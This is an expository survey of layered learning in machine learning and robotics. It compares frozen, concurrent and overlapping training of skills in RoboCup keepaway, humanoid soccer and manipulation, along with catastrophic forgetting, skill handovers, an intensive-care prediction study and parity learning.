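The networks learn by neuroevolution, an evolutionary search over their weights. These experiments evolve each network's hidden units separately. For a network with two hidden units, the program keeps two populations of 100 units each. It draws one unit from each population, joins them into a network, lets the network play, and credits the score to both units. After an average of about ten trials per unit, the program ranks the units by average score, breeds from the top quarter, and replaces the bottom half with the offspring.

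To train a finished layer further, the program fills a new population with altered copies of its network. Most copies differ from the original slightly and a few differ greatly, so the search starts near the old skill but can move far from it.

### Two layers that need each other

Whiteson and Stone compared frozen and concurrent training on the top two layers, pass evaluation and get open. They chose this pair because neither order of training works well. The pass evaluator should practise with teammates who move as they will in a game, but those teammates haven't yet learned to get open. If get open is trained first, it has to learn good positions for a passer whose choices are still unknown. Whiteson and Stone trained the evaluator first, with receivers that chased the ball throughout, although in a game a teammate does that only after a pass to it.

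Both versions trained the first three layers in the same way. In one, the evaluator then stayed fixed while the get-open network evolved in full games of keepaway. In the other, the concurrent version, the two networks evolved together and shared a score, the number of passes completed in 20 games. Averaged over seven runs, the concurrent version did better, and after the second generation the difference was statistically significant at the 95% level.

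A poor practice exercise might have explained this result, so Whiteson and Stone designed another that they expected to be more like a real game. In it, the receivers stood still until the passer chose one. With the new exercise, the frozen version did worse than before and the concurrent version did better, which widened the gap. The new evaluator was weaker as a finished skill but a better starting point for further learning. A designer who compared the two exercises only by the frozen version's performance would have chosen the worse one for concurrent training.

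They also tried leaving out the evaluator's exercise and evolving both networks from scratch in full games, on top of the first two layers. This beat the frozen version but did worse than concurrent layered learning, and significantly worse after generation 54. The early practice therefore helped, even though its result needed correcting.

Whiteson and Stone claimed only to have found one case where concurrent training is better, and they had picked two layers that depend on each other unusually strongly. They had several times found that an exercise did not prepare a lower layer for its later use. Concurrent training fixed the problem each time, but so did retraining the layer with a better exercise. In those cases concurrent training would have saved the designers work without improving the final result.

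### The ranking changes when the task gets harder

A designer can also drop the separate exercises for all the layers. In *coevolution*, several components evolve together, and each receives the score they jointly earn on the whole task. In *Evolving RoboCup Keepaway Players through Task Decomposition*, Whiteson, Kohl and colleagues (2003) found that coevolving the keepers' networks worked better than sequential layered learning, and concluded that designers should avoid constraining the search too much. The 2005 article added concurrent layered learning and a harder version of the task, on which coevolution no longer performed best.

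The easier version keeps the hand-written decision tree. In the harder version, a fifth network, the *switch network*, replaces the tree and chooses at every moment whether to pass to one teammate or the other, intercept, or get open. It is the top layer in the layered methods. Without the tree, the get-open network can no longer train in full games, so it trains in a separate exercise in which one keeper tries to pass to another beyond a taker.

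One baseline was a single network that had to learn everything from scratch, a form of monolithic learning. The other was a hand-written player that ran straight to the ball, passed to the less obstructed teammate, and otherwise kept its distance from everyone.

The taker began at 10% of the keepers' speed. Each time the keepers averaged more than two passes a game, the taker sped up by 5% of their speed. Each method had seven runs of 250 generations, with 20,000 games per generation. The hand-written player coped with a taker at 50% of the keepers' speed.

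| Method | How the lower skills learn | Easier task: hand-written tree | Harder task: learned switch network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monolithic | No separate skills | Never got beyond the slowest taker | The same network, since it uses neither tree nor switch |
| Coevolution | All together, in full games | Reached a full-speed taker | Little better than monolithic |
| Sequential layered learning | In their own exercises, then frozen | Beat the hand-written player's 50%, but fell well behind the other two layouts | Much better than coevolution, but below the hand-written player |
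| Concurrent layered learning | In their own exercises, then reopened for the top layer | Reached a full-speed taker | Best, and the only method to beat the hand-written player |

On the easier task, freezing prevented the team from learning a better way to intercept the ball. The intercept network's exercise rewarded reaching the ball quickly, so it learned to do that. The coevolved interceptor instead approached the ball from an angle, which took longer but left the keeper better placed for its next pass, and the team scored more. The frozen stack could not learn this approach because the intercept exercise didn't reward it and no later layer could change the skill.

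Whiteson and colleagues attribute coevolution's failure on the harder task to a very large search space with little guidance. With the hand-written tree, each skill is used at roughly sensible moments from the first game, so a better interceptor soon raises the score. A switch network that starts at random may never call a good interceptor when it is needed, and a good switch network cannot raise the score much while all the skills beneath it are still poor. This circular dependence probably explains much of the failure. Training the skills in separate exercises avoids it because each skill becomes usable before the switch network has to choose among them.

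The layered methods also had more training. Their lower layers trained in the exercises for 200 extra generations on the easier task and 325 on the harder one, though most of these generations took far less computing than generations of full games. It is hard to say how much of coevolution's deficit this explains. Even the best method did not do well on the harder task against a full-speed taker, and Whiteson and colleagues ran their final comparison with the taker at half speed.

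They tried only one form of concurrent training, in which all lower layers stayed frozen until the top layer began training and were then unfrozen together. On the easier task they preferred coevolution to concurrent layered learning, because it did at least as well and did not require the designer to invent exercises.

### Better dribbling, slower learning

In *A Study of Layered Learning Strategies Applied to Individual Behaviors* (2015), Leottau, Ruiz-del-Solar and colleagues measured both sides of the trade-off in a single skill. A simulated NAO, a small humanoid robot, had to dribble a ball from its own goal to the opponent's. The program controlled the robot's forward, sideways and turning speeds. In the layered versions, the robot first learned movement skills without the ball, such as lining itself up with a target.

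The sequential version froze the sideways and turning speeds after this first layer and learned only how fast to walk forwards with the ball. The concurrent version relearned all three speeds with the ball, starting from the earlier skill. A third version froze most of the first layer and relearned a small part, and a fourth learned all three speeds from scratch.

Leottau and colleagues combined speed and ball control in one score:

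F = ½ [(100 − S) + T]

Here *S* is the robot's average forward speed as a percentage of its maximum, and *T* is the percentage of time in which it had lost proper control of the ball. A lower *F* is better.

| Version | S (%) | T (%) | F | Training episodes to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concurrent | 74.8 | 14.7 | 19.9 | 1,391 |
| From scratch | 64.4 | 13.9 | 24.8 | 1,594 |
| Sequential | 61.5 | 16.8 | 27.7 | 66 |
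| Partly reopened | 57.5 | 26.3 | 34.4 | 53 |

The concurrent version produced the best dribbler but took about 20 times as many episodes as the sequential one. The extra episodes matter most for physical robots, because each one takes time and wears the robot. Leottau and colleagues hoped that the partly reopened version, which took 53 episodes, would make learning on real robots practical.

The episode counts are only rough, because neither method's best policy met the threshold when tested separately. The threshold was an F of at most 27, but the best sequential policy scored 27.7 and the best partly reopened policy 34.4. The twentyfold difference in episodes still suggests that freezing sped up learning considerably, though to a lower standard than the threshold.

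The versions differed in more than what they froze. The partly reopened version chose its speed using only the distance to the ball, while the others also used two angles, which may explain much of its poor control. The concurrent version had a special technique for trying actions close to those of the earlier skill. It did better than learning from scratch, so this kind of head start helped, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the technique from that of concurrent training in general.

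### When a later layer erases an earlier one

In keepaway, reopening a skill improved it because it was retrained in the game where the keepers would use it. Retraining with a different aim can destroy the skill, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. Mondesire (2014) found in his doctoral thesis, *Complementary Layered Learning*, that forgetting can leave layered learning no better than monolithic learning. The same can happen when a learner holds on to old skills so firmly that it struggles to acquire new ones.

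In Stone and Veloso's layered learning, each layer had a separate function, so training the pass evaluator could not alter the interceptor. This work instead uses a single policy and retrains it at each layer for a new subtask.

*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting with Complementary Layered Learning* (2023) illustrates the problem with a string of 20 bits. The final score is the number of ones at the start multiplied by the number of zeros at the end, so the best string is ten ones followed by ten zeros, which scores 100. The first layer rewards only leading ones and produces a string of 20 ones. The second rewards only trailing zeros and turns every one into a zero, so the third has to restore half of the ones.

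The same paper reports a more realistic experiment in which four simulated drones had to survey a grid of 50 by 50 squares before time ran out. The first layer taught refuelling, the second taught taking off and surveying, and the third taught the complete job. With Q-learning, the drones refuelled perfectly after the first layer, but their refuelling score fell to zero after the second, where the reward counted only the squares they visited. Their score for taking off and surveying then fell from 82% to 73% during the third layer.

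The remedy was a long-term memory. At the end of each layer, the program stored what the policy did in each situation, and in the final layer it sometimes tried these stored actions instead of random ones. Over 100 runs, this raised the average score on the complete job by 9% with Q-learning and by 13% with a simple evolutionary method. These gains were modest, considering that refuelling had disappeared completely. The experimenters deliberately chose tasks that provoke forgetting, so the size of the losses is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

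Freezing a separate lower layer prevents this kind of loss. A designer who trains the layer further should make sure that the later training still requires the old skill wherever it matters, and not assume that the layer's earlier test results still apply.

### Frozen controllers in humanoid robots

Engineers building humanoid robots now face the same choice. Many of their systems have a lower policy that keeps the robot balanced and moves its joints, and a planner above it that tells the robot where to walk or place its hands. *HuGo* (2026) describes this split as common and leaves the lower policy unmodified. *SWAP* (2026), on avoiding collisions, freezes the lower policy so that the planner has a fixed set of actions. *HLO-AMP* (2026), on moving objects, follows the sequential recipe closely. Its lower policy learns to imitate human movement, then stays frozen while the planner trains.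 It also converts the planner's commands into a form meant to keep them within the range used to train the lower policy.

That precaution addresses *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations a layer was trained on and those in which it is used. As the planner learns, it may start sending commands that the frozen controller was never trained to follow.

In *REFINE-DP*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared freezing the controller with continuing to train it, on tasks such as carrying a box and opening a door. They first trained the planner on demonstrations, which gave success rates of 50–70% in simulation. They then improved the planner by reinforcement learning, either keeping the controller frozen or updating the two in turn.

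Unfreezing the controller did not raise the final success rate, because tuning the planner alone had already brought it above 90%. But it improved the movements, which the success rate does not measure. The error in the orientation of the robot's hands fell by up to half compared with the original controller. When Gu and colleagues kept the controller frozen and tuned only the planner, the planner could learn to send excessive commands, which the controller followed less accurately and with jerky movements.

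With the updated controller, the planner needed 20 iterations instead of 40 to reach 90% success. This count excludes the controller updates, which took half of the joint training time, so the overall saving is unclear. On a real robot, the full method succeeded in 50–75% of trials, depending on the task, but Gu and colleagues give no comparable figures for a frozen controller.

In *H^2MARL*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) report a larger effect for a simulated walking humanoid. Training the planner and controller separately instead of together doubled the error in walking speed and raised the energy used for movement from 1.5 to 12.0 on their scale. Only the steadiness of the torso improved. But the system was sensitive to other changes too, and removing two terms from the reward while still training jointly raised energy use to 14.3. The experiment supports training the two levels together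 in this system, but it is weak evidence for how much freezing harms performance in general.

Joint training now usually starts with two policies that already work, which makes the search easier than coevolution from scratch. The greater danger now is damaging the lower policy. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) examines systems in which one model gives instructions in words and another turns them into robot movements. When the lower model was trained further on demonstrations from the test environment, the whole system performed poorly. This was probably because the lower model became worse at following instructions when the wording changed slightly, and the upper model depended on that ability.

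Fine-tuning a layer can also fail when there is no layer above it. *Shape Your Body* (2026), a study of robot design, compares frozen and fine-tuned walking policies on several simulated robots. Fine-tuning nearly doubled the policy's score for one design of a robot called Golem, from 20.3 to 39.1, but for another design it cut the score from 12.4 to zero in all three runs.

Designers can limit this risk by retraining less of the earlier layers. MacAlpine and Stone (2018) keep most of each earlier layer frozen and retrain only the parts that make separately learned skills work together.

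## What goes wrong where separately learned skills meet, and how is it repaired?

In *Overlapping Layered Learning*, MacAlpine and Stone (2018) decided which parts of earlier layers to reopen after watching separately learned skills fail together. They were training UT Austin Villa, their team in RoboCup's 3D league. Its players are simulated Nao robots, 57 centimetres tall, with 22 joints. To kick or stand up, a robot moves through a fixed series of poses with learned joint angles. To walk, it uses a hand-written *walk engine* that turns a requested direction into steps, with learned values for quantities such as step length and torso height.

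The team taught each kick to a robot standing at a fixed spot behind the ball. The kicks worked well from there but poorly after a walk, because the robot stopped in a slightly different place. The slower kicks also take at least a second to reach the ball after the walk ends, and a robot that is still unsteady can fall over in that time. MacAlpine and Stone had first tried to teach the kicks directly with the walk, but the stopping position varied too much for the robot to learn them.

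The transition from getting up to walking failed for a less obvious reason. The robots learned to stand up before they learned to walk, so that a fall would not end a training run. Each fall during walking practice should then have given them practice at walking immediately after getting up. But as the walk improved, the robots almost never fell, so late training produced little of the data that kept the two layers compatible. The finished walk had therefore had little practice at following a getup, and a robot that did fall could stand up and topple again as soon as it had to walk.

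The robot also usually fell when it switched between its general walk and a forward sprint that the team had first tuned separately. Sequential layered learning was enough to fix this. The team froze the general walk and relearned the sprint on an obstacle course that made the robot switch between them many times. Freezing the lower layer therefore does not prevent a good transition, provided that the upper layer's training includes the transition and the lower layer itself does not need to change.

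### Reopening only the seam

For the other cases MacAlpine and Stone used *overlapping layered learning*, in which the designer reopens some parameters of earlier layers while training a later one. These reopened parameters are the *seam*. Several layers can also train independently before a later layer combines them. In concurrent layered learning, the extreme case, the overlap is complete.

The method has three forms. In *combining independently learned behaviours*, the robot learns two skills separately, then relearns some of their parameters on a task that needs both. The team's fast kick is the simplest case. It has 33 parameters for the poses and two for where the robot should stand, forwards and sideways, relative to the ball. The kick is so quick that the robot has little time to lose its balance, so only the position matters. The team froze the poses and the walk, made the robot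 approach the ball from many starting points, and relearned the two position parameters. For the three slower kicks, it relearned all 73 parameters, because the poses have to keep the robot steady.

In *partial concurrent layered learning*, a robot relearns part of an earlier layer while learning something new. The team used this method to score directly from the kickoff, which the rules allow only if another player touches the ball first. One robot learned to touch the ball so lightly that it barely moved. Another learned to kick it high and far, but low enough at the goal line to go in. To combine the two skills, the team relearned each robot's position and angle relative to the ball, so that the robots would not collide, and added a parameter for how long the first robot waits before its touch. Neither robot could have learned this delay alone, because it matters only when both are on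 the pitch. Since the touch and the kick were learned separately, combining them is also an example of the first form.

*Previous learned layer refinement* retrains an early layer once a later one exists. The team did this with getting up, which has nine parameters for a robot lying on its front and 26 for one lying on its back. In the original exercise, the robot lost one point for each second it spent off its feet, over a period of four seconds. In the new exercise, it also had to walk off in different directions as soon as it stood, and it lost five more points if it fell. A robot that got up instantly and then fell would score −5, worse than the −4 for lying on the ground throughout, so getting up faster could not make up for falling.

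### How the team searched for the parameters

The team tuned every behaviour with the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (*CMA-ES*), an evolutionary search over lists of numbers. It works as follows.

1. Start from one list of parameter values, taken from a hand-written skill or an earlier learned one. This list is the centre of a cloud of possible lists, which has the form of a bell curve in many dimensions.
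2. Draw a group of candidates at random from the cloud. The team used 150 at a time.
3. Let the robot attempt the task with each candidate, and score the attempt with an *objective function*.
4. Move the centre of the cloud to a weighted average of the best candidates.
5. Reshape the cloud so that it stretches further in the directions that have recently brought improvement. The covariance matrix, which gives the algorithm its name, records how far each parameter varies and which ones vary together. If a longer swing of the leg only works with more lean, for example, the cloud comes to stretch along that combination.
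6. Repeat, in this case for 100 to 300 generations.

Like other evolutionary searches, CMA-ES needs only the scores, and all 150 attempts can run at the same time on different computers.

The designer's knowledge enters through the objective function. For the fast kick after a walk, it was

f = −1, if the robot fails to kick the ball or falls over

f = d − max(2t − 10, 0), otherwise

Here *d* is the distance in metres that the ball travels forward, and *t* is the total time in seconds for the approach and the kick. The first five seconds carry no penalty, and each further second subtracts 2 from the score. A kick of seven metres that takes six seconds scores 7 − 2 = 5. Earlier, when the robot learned the kick from a standing start, only the kick was timed, and the penalty began after a quarter of a second.

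The team learned 19 behaviours with over 500 parameters, which MacAlpine and Stone believe is more than three times as many behaviours as in any earlier layered system. The learning took 705,000 trials and about five days on a computing cluster. A single computer would have needed about 561 days. Seven of the behaviours are joins (the four kicks, the two getups and the kickoff). The generation counts for each behaviour imply that these seven used 225,000 trials, so nearly a third of the trials went into making skills work together.

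MacAlpine and Stone compared the three kinds of layered learning on the fast kick. In the sequential version, the robot froze its approach walk and then learned all the kick's parameters. In the concurrent version, it learned the approach and the kick together. The overlapping version, which changed only the two position parameters at the end, did best on average over five runs. This fits their explanation that relearning fewer parameters leaves less to search. But they compared the methods on only one skill, the one that needed the fewest parameters relearned. The slower kicks needed every parameter relearned, so the result does not mean that relearning as few as possible is always best. A person has to judge how many to relearn, and MacAlpine and Stone leave automating that choice to future work.

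### What the joined skills were worth in matches

At RoboCup 2014, UT Austin Villa won 13 games and drew two, scoring 52 goals and conceding none. It had come second the year before. Most of its strategy, including the formations and the system that assigns players to positions, had not changed, so MacAlpine and Stone credit much of the improvement to the new low-level skills. Stone (2016) went further in the abstract of a talk, *Autonomous Learning Agents*, calling layered learning the "key deciding factor" in the team's recent championship.

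Fifteen games are too few to measure each part's contribution well, so MacAlpine and Stone played 1,000 games against each of the top three teams from 2013, then repeated them with parts of their own team switched off. The table gives the average goal difference per game.

| Opponent | Complete team | No scoring from kickoffs | No kicking in open play either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo3D | 2.73 | 2.06 | 1.79 |
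| UT Austin Villa 2013 | 1.53 | 1.23 | 0.83 |
| FC Portugal | 3.95 | 3.15 | 1.59 |
| Games lost, of 3,000 | 1 | 5 | 15 |

Each average is over 1,000 games, so chance cannot explain these differences. Attempts to score from the kickoff succeeded about 90% of the time against Apollo3D and FC Portugal, and over 60% of the time against the previous year's Austin Villa. Kicking in open play helped most against FC Portugal, nearly doubling the margin.

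Even when it could only dribble, the 2014 team beat its predecessor by 0.83 goals a game, more than half of its full margin. Other changes, probably including the relearned walks, must account for that part. The tests also switch off whole skills, so they measure the value of a working kick rather than the value of the joining method. Testing the method would require a team with the same kicks but no training where the skills meet. The closest comparison is the team's own 2011 entry, which tried to add kicks without overlapping layered learning and played worse with them than without. This supports joint training, though the two teams are also separated by three years of other development.

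The method also worked on different robot bodies. The league offers four variants of the standard robot, with changes such as longer legs, wider hips or added toes, and the researchers repeated the whole learning process for each. Teams made up of any one of the five types beat all three 2013 opponents on average. All of them ran in the same simulator, however, so these results don't show whether the method would work on real robots.

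### Matching one skill's ending to the next one's beginning

Outside soccer, researchers know the problem from *skill chaining*, a term George Konidaris and Andrew Barto used in 2009 for building a sequence of skills in which each ends where the next can begin. In *Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams*, Wagh, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe how a chain usually breaks. Let Dᵢ be the range of situations from which skill *i* learned to start, and Tᵢ₋₁ the range in which the previous skill actually ends. If Tᵢ₋₁ falls outside Dᵢ, the later skill starts under distribution shift, however well it works in isolation.

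*LodeStar* (2025), a paper on robot hands, sorts most earlier work into two remedies. One is to train the later skill to cope with wherever the earlier one ends, which widens Dᵢ. The other is to train the skills so that their boundaries line up. *Terminal-state regularisation*, which Youngwoon Lee and colleagues proposed in 2021, takes the second approach by giving the earlier skill extra reward during training for ending in states that resemble the next skill's starting states. UT Austin Villa had used both remedies. Its relearned getup ends in a stance from which the robot can walk, and its slower kicks learned to start from the unsteady positions the robot is in after walking.

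FC Portugal, which won the 3D league in 2022 and 2023, designed its skills from the outset to share a pattern of movement. People lift their feet alternately whether they are walking, running or dribbling a ball. *Designing a Skilled Soccer Team for RoboCup* (Abreu, Reis and Lau, 2023) describes how the team built such a pattern into its robots as a fixed bottom layer and trained the policies for different skills on top of it. The stepping continues while the robot changes skill, so the new skill takes over in the middle of a familiar movement. The team had come sixth in 2021, when, according to the paper, its individual skills were good but lacked cohesion. But it also rewrote all its software before 2022 and then introduced a dribble so hard to stop that the league changed its rules, so its titles are only weak evidence that the shared pattern helped.

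### Practising the handover

A direct way to widen the range of states from which a skill can start is to begin its practice where other skills end. *Playing Soccer Like Humans Do* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a Unitree G1 humanoid that learns to move around and to dribble, kick and trap a ball. One policy performs all four skills and receives a command that names the current one. Whenever the simulated robot finishes a skill without failing, the program stores the final state of the robot and the ball, and later practice episodes can start from these states.

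Shao and colleagues also trained a version without this step. The table compares how often each version succeeded in simulation, first from a skill's usual starting positions and then from where another skill had ended.

| Skill | Starting point | Without stored states (%) | With stored states (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick | Usual | 95.8 | 97.0 |
| Kick | End of a dribble | 78.0 | 87.5 |
| Dribble | Usual | 87.8 | 89.9 |
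| Dribble | End of a run | 71.5 | 78.5 |
| Trap | Usual | 98.1 | 83.1 |
| Trap | End of a dribble | 71.0 | 53.0 |

Training from the stored states clearly improved kicking and dribbling when they followed another skill, but hardly changed them from their usual starts. It closed about half of the gap for the kick and less for the dribble. The same training made trapping worse from every starting point, including its usual one, so the handover itself is not the cause. Shao and colleagues attribute the decline to a habit of blocking fast passes with an outstretched leg, which makes the ball bounce too far away. Since one policy controls all four skills, practising the others may have interfered with trapping.

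*SkillX* (Ye, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) also uses a single policy but makes the change of skill gradual. The policy receives a weight for each skill, and the weights add up to 1. During a switch from dribbling to shooting, the weight on dribbling falls from 1 to 0 while the weight on shooting rises, and the reward shifts in the same proportion. Training starts with long stretches of a single skill, which are gradually shortened so that the robot has to switch more often.

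In Ye and colleagues' hardest test, a simulated robot had to trap the ball, dribble it to three points in turn and then shoot. Over 1,000 trials, the full system completed the sequence 81.7% of the time, compared with 45.6% for the best of five rival methods. Without the gradual shortening, its success rate fell to 30.4%. On a shorter sequence of one dribble and one shot, the same omission lowered the success rate only from 88.0% to 85.5%. Practice at switching therefore mattered far more in the long sequence, and a designer who tested only the short one would have missed its importance.

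On a real robot, the system succeeded in eight of ten dribbles, eight of ten shots and six of ten attempts to dribble and then shoot. Two skills that each succeed 80% of the time would both succeed about 64% of the time if switching between them caused no extra failures, so the result doesn't suggest that switching did. But ten trials are too few to rule out a fairly large effect, and a person gave the command to switch.

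Some designers avoided the problem by adding a scripted pause after a kick so the robot can steady itself. *Locomotion-Grounded Humanoid Soccer* (2026) replaces that pause with a learned return to walking. It also examines whether the robot stays upright if it has to abandon a kick mid-swing, a handover that never happens when every skill runs to completion.

### Steering the end of a skill

All these methods need further training. *SkillWeave* (Tamura, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead leaves both skills unchanged and intervenes only while the first is finishing. The robot, an arm with a four-fingered hand, learned each part of a task from 100 human demonstrations. The robot's policies are *diffusion policies*, which turn random noise into a short series of movements, so each proposal is slightly different.

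Near the end of a skill, the program asks the policy for several proposals and predicts where each would leave the robot. It compares each predicted state *s* with the states in which demonstrations of the next skill began, using the average distance to the *K* nearest of them:

d(s) = (1/K) × (sum of the distances from s to its K nearest starting states)

The robot carries out the proposal with the smallest *d*, and the program repeats the process until *d* falls below a set threshold or time runs out. Every movement is still one that the first skill's own policy proposed.

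Tamura and colleagues tried this on three real tasks: picking up a cube and turning it in the hand, unscrewing a nut and putting it in a container, and positioning a kettle, opening its lid and setting it down. They first measured each part alone and multiplied the success rates to find what a chain with perfect handovers should achieve. For the nut, the parts succeeded 85%, 75% and 30% of the time, for an expected 19% overall. The expected rate averaged 30% across the three tasks. With steering, the robot achieved 27%, or 16 successes in 60 trials, compared with three successes without it.

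Most of the loss at the handovers had gone, and the remaining failures came mainly from the skills themselves. With only 20 trials per task the figures are uncertain, but a difference of 16 to three is unlikely to be luck. The distance *d* covers only the positions of the robot's wrist, arm and hand, so steering the hand will not help if the first skill has left the surrounding objects in an unfamiliar arrangement.

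### When the earlier skill has changed the scene

Wagh and colleagues studied that kind of failure by having a simulated robot arm in kitchen scenes perform chains of three skills, such as opening a drawer, placing a bowl on a plate and placing a bowl in a cabinet. The arm had learned each skill by imitating demonstrations that began from a standard scene. The skills succeeded 79% of the time on average when performed alone. In the ten worst chains, the arm completed the first skill 88.5% of the time, the first two 34.3%, and all three 7.6%.

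To find the cause, the researchers waited until the robot stalled, then used the simulator to return parts of the scene to their positions in the demonstrations.

| What the simulator put back | Chains completed (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.8 |
| The arm | 13.2 |
| The arm and the drawers | 21.2 |
| The arm and other objects that earlier skills had moved | 26.8 |
| The whole scene | 51.8 |

The first row is higher than 7.6% because it comes from a separate, smaller run. Returning the arm to its normal position made almost no difference, and the object that the next skill had to handle was usually within a centimetre of its normal place. Most of the trouble came from objects that the next skill did not have to touch, such as a drawer left open when every demonstration had shown it closed. Restoring the drawers and the other objects together helped more than the sum of the gains from restoring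 each separately, so a partial repair can look less promising than it is.

Retrying did not solve the problem. In one test, a skill succeeded in 35% of attempts from its normal start, and at least once in every set of eight. From the state that an earlier skill had left behind, all eight attempts failed. A different kind of policy trained on the same demonstrations also failed from that state. *Long-VLA* (2025) finds a similar problem in vision-language-action models, which are larger and turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They do worse on a task when it follows others than when it starts afresh.

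Wagh and colleagues therefore taught the robot to restore the scene. A small network estimates from the camera image how far the current skill has progressed and signals when progress stops. Another learned skill then returns the drawer to its original position, and the interrupted skill resumes. They also retrained the later skills a little on the imperfectly restored scenes. In the ten worst chains, this system completed all three skills 26.5% of the time. A version that got the same extra attempts but restored nothing completed them 12.9% of the time, so restoring the scene accounts for much of the gain.

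The statistical evidence is weak. The improvement over the original 7.6% is barely significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.047), and neither the tidying nor the retraining produces a significant improvement on its own. On a real arm, a version of the system rescued three of 21 stalled attempts, compared with none of 19 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

The tidying skill is also limited to moving drawers, so the success rate stayed at zero in three chains where a loose object was in the way. Wagh and colleagues point out that restoring a scene makes sense only when the changes were side effects. If the robot has opened a drawer to put something in it, closing the drawer undoes work that the next skill depends on. Their system did not make this distinction. In one chain where the later skill had to operate a drawer, tidying cut the success rate from 25% to 10%.

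## Does learning in layers beat learning the whole task at once?

The UT Austin Villa experiments switched individual skills on and off, but none of the teams had learned the whole task at once. Few experiments compare the two approaches, and the oldest provide the weakest evidence. CMUnited went further at RoboCup than the two teams evolved by genetic programming, Luke's in 1997 and Andre and Teller's in 1998. But the teams also had different programmers, learning algorithms and basic skills, any of which could explain the results.

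Stone and Veloso also count Luke's team as an attempt at monolithic learning, although its skills were written by hand and only the behaviour built on them evolved. In this respect it was rather like CMUnited after that team switched to hand-written interception.

A fairer test uses the same task and learning algorithm for both methods and changes only whether the task is divided. The keepaway experiments came close to this, and in them the single network never progressed beyond playing against the slowest taker.

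### Two controlled comparisons

Steven Gustafson and William Hsu compared the two approaches on keepaway in *Layered Learning in Genetic Programming for a Cooperative Robot Soccer Problem* (2001). In the standard version, genetic programming evolved the keepers in the full game from the start. In the layered version, the keepers first evolved to pass accurately with no defender on the pitch, and the last generation from that exercise became the first generation for the full game. The layered version reached better scores, and reached them sooner. The passing exercise provided only a starting point, because evolution could still change any part of the program during the full game.

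The second comparison, in *Early Anomaly Detection in Time Series*, comes from intensive care. Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares tried to predict two kinds of emergency from readings taken every minute. An acute hypotensive episode is a half-hour in which blood pressure is below a fixed threshold at least 90% of the time. A tachycardia episode is defined the same way, but with heart rate above 100 beats per minute. The program uses an hour of readings to predict whether an episode will occur in the half-hour that starts one hour later, so that doctors have an hour's warning. The data came from 1,072 patients and contained nearly two million overlapping stretches of readings, of which only 3.5% led to a hypotensive episode.

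Such rare events are hard to learn, so the researchers defined a milder event in which the reading is past the threshold at least 45% of the time. Every full episode is also a mild event, but many mild events do not become full episodes. One classifier learned to predict mild events. A second, trained only on stretches that led to a mild event, learned to predict which mild events would become full episodes. The system raises an alarm if both predictions are positive. The researchers compared it with a single classifier that predicted full episodes directly, using the same algorithm, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees.

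| | Hypotension, direct | Hypotension, layered | Tachycardia, direct | Tachycardia, layered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes predicted in time (%) | 80.7 | 83.0 | 91.9 | 93.8 |
| Alarms that were right (%) | 8.9 | 9.0 | 13.0 | 13.6 |
| Average number of false alarms | 20.7 | 22.9 | 31.9 | 35.9 |
| Running time (seconds) | 15.6 | 102.3 | 7.4 | 70.9 |

In the second row, a burst of false alarms within an hour counts as one. Even so, about nine in ten alarms were false under either method.

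The layered system predicted about two percentage points more of the episodes than the direct method. Cerqueira and colleagues tried six ways of preparing the training data, five of which adjust the balance between rare and common cases, and the layered system predicted more episodes of both conditions under all six. But choosing the best of the six raised the direct method's figure for hypotension from 75.5% to 80.7%, a gain more than twice as large as the one layering then added. The layered system also raised more false alarms, so part of its advantage may come from raising alarms more readily. Comparing the two methods at the same number of false alarms would have shown whether it does.

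The experiment also departs from Stone and Veloso's definition of layered learning. The second classifier trains on actual mild events rather than those the first classifier predicts, so the two can train in parallel and neither affects the other's learning. Any gain therefore came from dividing the task into two questions.

Because the two classifiers were trained independently, the second was not trained on the first one's mistakes. When the first wrongly predicted a mild event, the second rejected the prediction in only 52% of cases for hypotension and 18% for tachycardia. Training the second classifier on the first one's actual output, as in Stone and Veloso's method, might have helped it catch more of these errors.

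### Why an intermediate answer can help

Both classifiers in the hospital study had the same readings as the direct one, so it isn't obvious why an extra question should help. The clearest explanation comes from a toy problem called *parity*, in which a learner is given a row of bits and must determine whether a hidden set of positions contains an odd number of ones.

Suppose there are four bits, A to D, and the hidden set is A, B and C. D has no effect on the answer, so the eight combinations of A, B and C cover every case.

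| A | B | C | Is the number of ones in A and B odd? | Is the number of ones in A, B and C odd? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | no | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | yes | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | yes | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | yes | no |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | no | no |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | no | yes |

Knowing A doesn't help the learner predict the final column. In the four rows where A is 1, the answer is "yes" twice and "no" twice. The same is true of B, of C, and of any two bits together: "yes" and "no" are equally common. A learner that looks for inputs related to the answer finds none until it happens to consider the right three together.

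Suppose a teacher also supplies the fourth column during training. The learner must first find which two bits produce that column, with six pairs to check. It must then find which two of its five values (the four bits and the new column) produce the final answer, with ten more pairs to check.

This saves nothing with four bits, but the saving grows quickly as bits are added. With 30 bits, there are about 155 million possible hidden sets of 15. If the teacher supplies the running answer after each additional bit of the hidden set, the learner instead has 14 smaller problems. The first involves 435 pairs and the last 903, and all 14 together involve 9,184.

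A neural network does not check sets one by one. It follows the gradient, which shows how a small change to each weight would alter the error. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah explained in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) why parity defeats this method too. Write each bit as +1 or −1, so that the parity of a set S is the product of its bits, χ_S(x). Let g(x) be how fast the network's output for input x changes as one of its weights changes. When the network trains on squared error, the only part of the gradient that depends on the hidden set is the average of χ_S(x) g(x) over all inputs. Over random inputs, the parities of different sets are uncorrelated with one another, and it follows that

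sum over all sets S of (average of χ_S(x) g(x))² ≤ average of g(x)²

All possible hidden sets share a fixed total. With 30 bits there are over a billion sets, so for a typical one the useful signal is at most about 1/33,000 of the usual size of g. With 100 bits it is about one part in 10¹⁵, and rounding errors and random variation in the examples the network sees will hide it. In the first of the small problems, only 435 pairs share the total, so the signal can be as large as 1/21.

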